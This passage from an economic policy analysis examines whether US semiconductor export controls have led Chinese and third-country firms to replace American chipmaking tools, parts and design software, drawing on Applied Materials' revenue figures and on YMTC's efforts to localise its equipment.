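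Controls are probably not the only reason, however. Applied Materials mentions new tax incentive agreements in Singapore in its fiscal 2025 results. In August 2026 it announced a $500 million campus there, which more than doubles its Singaporean advanced cleanroom capacity. The company says the campus will support the expansion of AI infrastructure. Toolmakers might have built much of this capacity without controls, though perhaps more slowly.

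Moving production abroad reduces US exports and factory jobs, and Allen considers it one of the most striking effects of the controls. It is not design-out, though, because a Chinese fab that buys an Applied Materials machine from Singapore still depends on an American company and its technology.

### What toolmakers still sell in China

Company accounts avoid this problem because toolmakers report revenue by the customer's location. Allen found that the three US toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is again an estimate. ASML and the two leading Japanese equipment companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also did better in China than elsewhere over the period. Until 2024, the controls had not reduced US toolmakers' total sales in China, although they may have kept those sales from growing more.

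Applied Materials' results show what has happened since. The last column is the company's total revenue minus its revenue in China.

| Applied Materials | China revenue | China's share of revenue | Revenue elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to October 2024 | $10.12 billion | 37% | $17.06 billion |
| Year to October 2025 | $8.53 billion | 30% | $19.84 billion |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $2.14 billion | 30% | $4.91 billion |
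| Quarter to July 2025 | $2.55 billion | 35% | $4.75 billion |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $1.96 billion | 29% | $4.84 billion |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $2.51 billion | 28% | $6.61 billion |

China's share of the company's revenue peaked at 45 percent in the first quarter of fiscal 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. The share later fell to 28 percent, but in dollars, the company's China revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was almost the same as in an average quarter of fiscal 2024.

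China's share of revenue fell between the quarter ending in July 2025 and the quarter ending in July 2026 almost entirely because revenue from other countries grew. Revenue from China fell by less than 2 percent, while revenue from other countries rose by 39 percent. If revenue from other countries had stayed flat, China's share would have fallen only from 35 percent to about 34.5 percent.

Fiscal 2025 was different, because China revenue fell by $1.6 billion. On an earnings call transcribed by MarketBeat (2025), chief executive Gary Dickerson said that several changes to trade rules had shrunk the part of the Chinese market open to the company. (Dickerson put China's share at 28 percent for the year, lower than in the table, because that figure covers only chipmaking systems and services.)

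Washington banned these sales, so their loss is poor evidence that customers wanted to stop buying American equipment. Some of the buyers may have switched to Chinese toolmakers, whose market share rose that year, but they had to give up the American machines. The design-out argument depends more on customers who could still legally buy American equipment and chose not to. Revenue figures combine both kinds of lost sales.

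### Stockpiling

Stockpiling may explain both the rise in Chinese purchases up to 2024 and part of the fall afterwards. Allen thinks Chinese fabs bought foreign tools early because they expected tighter controls, just as Huawei had stockpiled several years' supply of US chips. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another equipment company, told investors that Chinese purchases would probably fall soon because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling the next month. Some of the tools had probably not been installed yet.

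If Chinese fabs stockpiled American machines, toolmakers' record Chinese revenue in 2023 and 2024 may include sales that would otherwise have come later, so it is weak evidence that the controls did no harm. The fall in revenue in 2025 is equally weak evidence that fabs are replacing American tools with alternatives, because a fab with uninstalled American machines in storage has less need to order more.

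Applied Materials' China revenue was back at $2.5 billion by mid-2026. The memory and AI boom probably caused this recovery, which stockpiling does not explain. The boom also makes it hard to tell how much the earlier purchases reduced later demand.

### How much was backfill

US toolmakers and third-country firms both increased their revenue in China until 2024. Third-country firms therefore did not take enough American sales to shrink the US toolmakers' Chinese business. They may still have taken some, because a company's sales can grow while its market share falls.

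Total revenue figures also do not show where in China the substitution happened. After October 2022, American firms could still sell many tools to fabs running older processes, which were expanding quickly. An American toolmaker could therefore lose every order from SMIC's most advanced fab to a Japanese competitor and still report record sales in China. McGuire's complaint about allied firms concerns sales to advanced fabs, so the aggregate figures do not contradict him.

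### Growth outside China

Allen argues that the controls moved demand for advanced tools to other countries more than they destroyed it. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers and that it matters little which country makes them. If Chinese fabs cannot make advanced chips, fabs in Taiwan or South Korea buy the tools and make the chips instead.

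Applied Materials' results for fiscal 2025 are consistent with this. Its revenue rose by $2.8 billion in Taiwan and $1.1 billion in South Korea, together more than twice the revenue it lost in China. The AI boom would have created much of that demand anyway, so the gains are not simply sales that moved from China.

Crosignani and colleagues counted customers, which misses increased sales to existing ones. If a customer in Taiwan doubles its orders, the number of relationships stays the same, though the added orders may fully replace those of a lost Chinese buyer. This matters more for toolmakers than for most of the suppliers in the study, because toolmakers sell to a small number of very large chipmakers.

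Applied Materials has kept growing, with revenue up 53 percent to $10.41 billion in its latest quarter, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Toolmakers are short of capacity, so they also lose less from a forbidden sale to China than they would in a slump, because another customer is waiting for the machine.

The boom has so far also protected Applied Materials from the damage to research that Reinsch and his co-authors predict. The company spent $1.10 billion on research, development and engineering in the quarter to July 2026, 22 percent more than a year earlier, even though its China revenue slipped. It might have spent more if Washington had not blocked some of its sales. A downturn would test the prediction better, because orders from Taiwan and South Korea would no longer grow fast enough to offset the sales American toolmakers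 had lost in China.

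## Which US inputs have not been replaced

How long American suppliers' losses last depends on whether other firms can supply what the Americans still sell. Chinese firms might develop their own tools and software, and firms in third countries might build tools without US parts, as European satellite makers did with satellites after 1999.

### Third-country toolmakers

Nobody in this debate seems to have documented a third-country toolmaker removing US content to escape US rules. Allen and McGuire cite no such case, and Reinsch, whose argument such a case would help most, still called the matter a mystery in 2024.

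A toolmaker could have replaced some American parts without outsiders knowing, because toolmakers keep their parts lists confidential. Satellite makers advertised their "ITAR-free" products, but a toolmaker that still depends on other American parts and on American customers has good reason to keep quiet. Dutch and Japanese firms have also had little need to replace American parts while Commerce exempts their countries from its strictest rule. The lack of known cases is therefore poor evidence of what they would do if the MATCH Act ended that exemption.

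Andre Barbe and Will Hunt argued in a 2022 CSET brief that direct product rules work in the short run but in the long run give firms an incentive to design out US technology. Fuller's *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (2021) argued that foreign firms would become more willing to cooperate with Chinese efforts as US sanctions widened.

Allen's industry sources offer some indirect evidence. They described Chinese customers who want US citizens out of the supply chain and tools shipped from outside the United States. A Japanese etcher containing an American power generator could meet both demands, since they concern who works on a tool and where it ships from. Allen's CSIS paper also quotes a Japanese executive whose company planned to "develop duplicate supply chains", one for each bloc. This was a plan, and the quote does not mention US parts.

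Japan's trade figures are the other indirect evidence. *The Impact of the U.S.-China Conflict and the Strengthening of Export Controls* (Hayakawa, Ito and colleagues, 2022) studied monthly exports by product and destination from 2017 to 2021. It found that Japan's own export controls had no significant effect but US restrictions on Huawei did. According to Deseatnicov and colleagues' summary of the economists' 2023 article, Japanese exports of phones and related products to China fell markedly after Commerce widened the foreign direct product rule in August 2020.

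The fall in exports suggests that firms either obeyed the rule or lost orders because other firms did. If firms had redesigned their products to escape the rule, they could have kept selling them, and exports would not have fallen.

*The ripple beyond borders* (Hayakawa and Ito, 2025) supports the second explanation. It compares 17 Japanese suppliers to Huawei with similar Japanese firms. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020, although they did not make the advanced chips that the rule restricted. The Korean and Taiwanese companies that made those chips stopped supplying Huawei that September, so Huawei could not build as many phones and needed fewer Japanese parts.

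The chipmakers that complied were therefore mostly in South Korea and Taiwan. They gave up a very large customer, which suggests that they could not remove American tools from their production lines, or did not think it worth the cost. The Japanese suppliers had little reason to redesign their products, since their total sales held steady or grew. But the data stop in 2021, and replacing the US technology in a chip production line would take much longer than 16 months.

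### Inspection tools and ion implanters

McGuire puts the five largest toolmakers' share of measurement and inspection tools at 100 percent. The five include ASML and Tokyo Electron, which are not US companies, so this is not a US share. The figure also cannot be right for all such tools, since Yole and Bernstein both found that Chinese firms supplied 10 to 12 percent of the ones bought in China in 2025. McGuire probably meant only the most advanced tools.

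On that reading, Chinese firms can replace some of what KLA, the American inspection specialist, sells for older processes. A leading-edge fab that wanted to avoid American inspection tools would need Dutch or Japanese equivalents. If McGuire is right that some advanced equipment comes only from US firms, the fab could not find an equivalent for every task.

The US position in ion implanters looks less secure. The best-known makers, Applied Materials and Axcelis, are American, but McGuire does not include implanters among the advanced tools for which he claims a 100 percent share, and he gives no US figure for them. Chinese firms gained more world market share in implanters in 2025 than in any other type of tool, though it is unclear whether they took it from American firms.

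### Parts inside other countries' tools

McGuire says ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced tools rely on sophisticated subcomponents that only US firms make. He does not name the parts or estimate their share of a tool's value.

The best-known US input that has not been replaced is the light source in ASML's lithography machines, made by Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. A Japanese firm, Gigaphoton, makes competing light sources for older, deep ultraviolet machines, but extreme ultraviolet sources have no commercial alternative. ASML could move Cymer's production to Europe, but the technology would still be American in origin, so a direct product rule might still cover the machines.

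The US share of the content in Chinese tools is unknown. Commerce has blocked American parts for most Chinese toolmakers, but the controls have gaps. In *Export Control Loopholes*, his testimony at the same hearing as McGuire, Ball (2025) said US and allied firms could still sell China some subcomponents, even for extreme ultraviolet machines. Ball had earlier helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and like McGuire he wants tighter controls.

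Chinese toolmakers seem to have trouble getting enough parts. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reported in November that slow component deliveries could delay revenue from their AI orders. The missing parts may or may not be American, since toolmakers everywhere are short of capacity. Local governments and chipmakers are trying to build up Chinese suppliers. *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that 17 companies have signed projects in Wuhan worth more than 6 billion yuan (over $800 million), near the fabs of the memory maker YMTC. These signings don't yet show whether the parts are good enough.

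### Chip design software

Design software has the most estimates, and they conflict. In the CSIS series' October 2025 report on EDA, Reinsch and colleagues say that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA's combined share of the Chinese market fell from about 90 percent to nearly 70 percent in some six years, but later in the report they put the current share at over 80 percent. An analyst cited in TechNode (2025), who had also studied the industry in 2019, estimates that the share fell from over 90 percent to around 80 percent.

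The safer reading is that the big three's share fell from 90 to about 80 percent, because two of the three figures support it. That would mean their competitors' share doubled from 10 to 20 percent, whereas a fall to 70 percent would mean it tripled.

Both figures include Siemens EDA, which belongs to a German company, so neither is a share for US firms alone. The competitors that Reinsch and colleagues name include the American firms Ansys and Keysight and Japan's Zuken, as well as China's Empyrean. A fall in the big three's share therefore overstates Chinese gains if some of the business went to smaller American firms.

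Cadence's China revenue was $550 million in fiscal 2024, down by more than $100 million from the year before, according to TrendForce. Reinsch and colleagues value the Chinese EDA market at $1.69 billion in 2023. If the two figures cover the same kinds of products, Cadence alone had roughly 38 percent or more of the market in 2023.

A Chinese chip designer that switched to Siemens would still depend on a supplier subject to US law. The Siemens subsidiary that makes the software is based in the United States, and Commerce's May 2025 restrictions covered it too. Its Calibre software, which checks finished designs before manufacturing, may be the hardest product to replace. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that over 90 percent of Chinese chip designers use it.

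Empyrean and other Chinese companies sell substitutes for US software for individual steps of chip design, but designing a chip takes more than 40 steps, and few companies anywhere cover them all. Software makers also need files from fabs that describe exactly what each fab's process can make, which they build into their products. A new Chinese supplier would struggle to get these files from Taiwan's TSMC, so its software might suit designs for Chinese fabs before it suited anything more advanced.

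Reinsch and colleagues say that export controls sped up design-out over the previous two years, but their figures compare the present with about 2019, so they do not show when in that period the decline happened. Their summary also presents design-out as less of a threat than the series as a whole does. In chip design, they consider a shortage of workers and weak enforcement of the controls bigger threats to US economic security. That concession is more credible because the funders included Applied Materials and an industry group for design software companies.

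### Can anyone make chips without US technology?

McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that "it is impossible to make chips without U.S. technology". In the same testimony, he estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the first claim. The two could both be true if Chinese tools depend on US parts or technology, but he does not show that they do. Elsewhere he limits the claim to advanced chips, which is much easier to defend.

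Washington cannot necessarily stop advanced chip production by cutting off new supplies, even though McGuire may be right that every advanced chip depends on US technology somewhere. McGuire describes SMIC South, home of China's largest 7-nanometre production line, as "completely cut off from all U.S. technology", yet it still makes advanced chips. This is probably because SMIC can no longer buy American tools or servicing but can keep running the machines it already has. Its Dutch and Japanese tools probably contain US parts as well. Ball adds that Tokyo Electron can sell Chinese firms tools that do the same job as restricted American ones.

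His 90-nanometre estimate would put an all-Chinese fab about two decades behind, since chipmakers first sold 90-nanometre chips in 2004. He cites a newspaper article about a Chinese lithography company, so the estimate probably reflects the limits of Chinese lithography, not of Chinese equipment in general. Chinese etching tools are much more advanced. Naura has used its etching tools successfully at 14 nanometres and is in the early stages of testing them on a 7-nanometre line at SMIC, according to a Reuters story in GDN Online. But a fab needs every type of tool, so the least advanced one sets the limit for an all-Chinese line.

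A July 2026 report, *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026), said that China had begun manufacturing its own immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by passing deep ultraviolet light through water. Immersion machines can make chips from 28 nanometres down to 7. Ball says every chip that Huawei and similar Chinese companies make depends on ASML's immersion machines. A Chinese version that worked in a fab would make McGuire's 90-nanometre limit out of date.

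After the machines are built, a fab still has to install one, show that it aligns each layer precisely with the layers beneath, and run it for months with few enough faults to make the chips worth selling. There is little sign of this so far. Yole estimates that Chinese firms had under 5 percent of China's lithography market in 2025. In November 2026, more than three months after Chen's report, YMTC was still relying on foreign lithography machines.

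Chinese fabs also have less need now to risk using a new machine. According to McGuire, they bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, 70 percent of all it sold, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. But he thinks they could not keep those machines running without ASML's engineers. If the Dutch government stopped the servicing, fabs would have a strong reason to try a Chinese machine, even an unreliable one.

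China is further from producing the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China needs 10 to 15 years to match them. ASML knows the technology better than anyone, but its chief executive also has an incentive to reassure investors.

### YMTC

YMTC is the best test of how far a determined Chinese company can get in replacing American suppliers. It makes NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones, computers and data centres. It began its campaign to remove American suppliers in 2019, about three years before Commerce put it on the Entity List in December 2022. The campaign included several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

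Even so, YMTC kept buying foreign tools on a large scale. A congressional investigation cited by McGuire found that YMTC was among the top 30 customers of every major US, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024, though some of those purchases came before the listing. McGuire also says that YMTC uses a network of subsidiaries to get restricted equipment, and that one of them, XMC, has easier licensing terms than YMTC.

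YMTC's newer fabs use many more Chinese tools. The shares below come from Lim (2026), *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격*, an article in South Korea's Financial News. The new fabs' eventual capacities come from Reuters.

| YMTC fab | Chinese share of tools | Wafers per month | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | About 20% | About 200,000 together | Running almost at full capacity |
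| 3 | Over 50% | 50,000 by the end of 2027, 100,000 eventually | About to start |
| 4 | 60–70% (goal) | 100,000 eventually | Construction due to begin in 2027 |

The 70 percent reported in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) and elsewhere is the upper end of YMTC's goal for Chinese tools in its fourth fab alone. *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that YMTC has held early talks with suppliers but has not placed formal orders.

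If each fab needs the same amount of equipment per wafer, Chinese tools would make up about 26 percent of the equipment in YMTC's first three fabs at the end of 2027. If the third and fourth fabs were at full capacity and Chinese tools made up 70 percent of the fourth's equipment, their share across all four would be about 40 percent. Their share by value would be lower if they are cheaper than foreign tools. At 55 percent of the foreign price, they would account for 56 percent of equipment spending in a fab where they made up 70 percent of the machines.

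YMTC may have missed a more ambitious goal for its third fab. In October 2025, market sources told DIGITIMES that the fab would use only Chinese equipment, according to *China's YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?* (2025). In April 2026, as equipment was being installed, the Chinese share was "more than half", according to Evertiq (2026). However, the sources may have confused the fab with a smaller project, a planned trial line with only Chinese tools, which Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* (2025) describes.

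YMTC had 14 percent of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix. Those chips came from its first two fabs, where about 80 percent of the equipment is foreign, so its commercial success does not yet show that Chinese tools work well at scale. Its third fab will provide the first evidence of how reliably a production line with mostly Chinese tools can make advanced memory.

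NAND also suits Chinese toolmakers because manufacturers improve it mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, which depends more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography. Naura already supplies etching tools for chips with more than 300 layers, the kind YMTC plans to make in its fourth fab. A processor maker could not simply copy YMTC's approach, because it would need better lithography, where Chinese firms are weakest.

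YMTC still buys lithography machines and inspection systems abroad. The lithography machines and some of the inspection systems can come from the Netherlands or Japan, so YMTC's new fabs could eventually buy very few American-branded tools. The fabs would then be close to US-free in the loosest sense, but they would still depend on any American parts in the Dutch and Japanese machines, and on two US-allied governments that could stop the sales.
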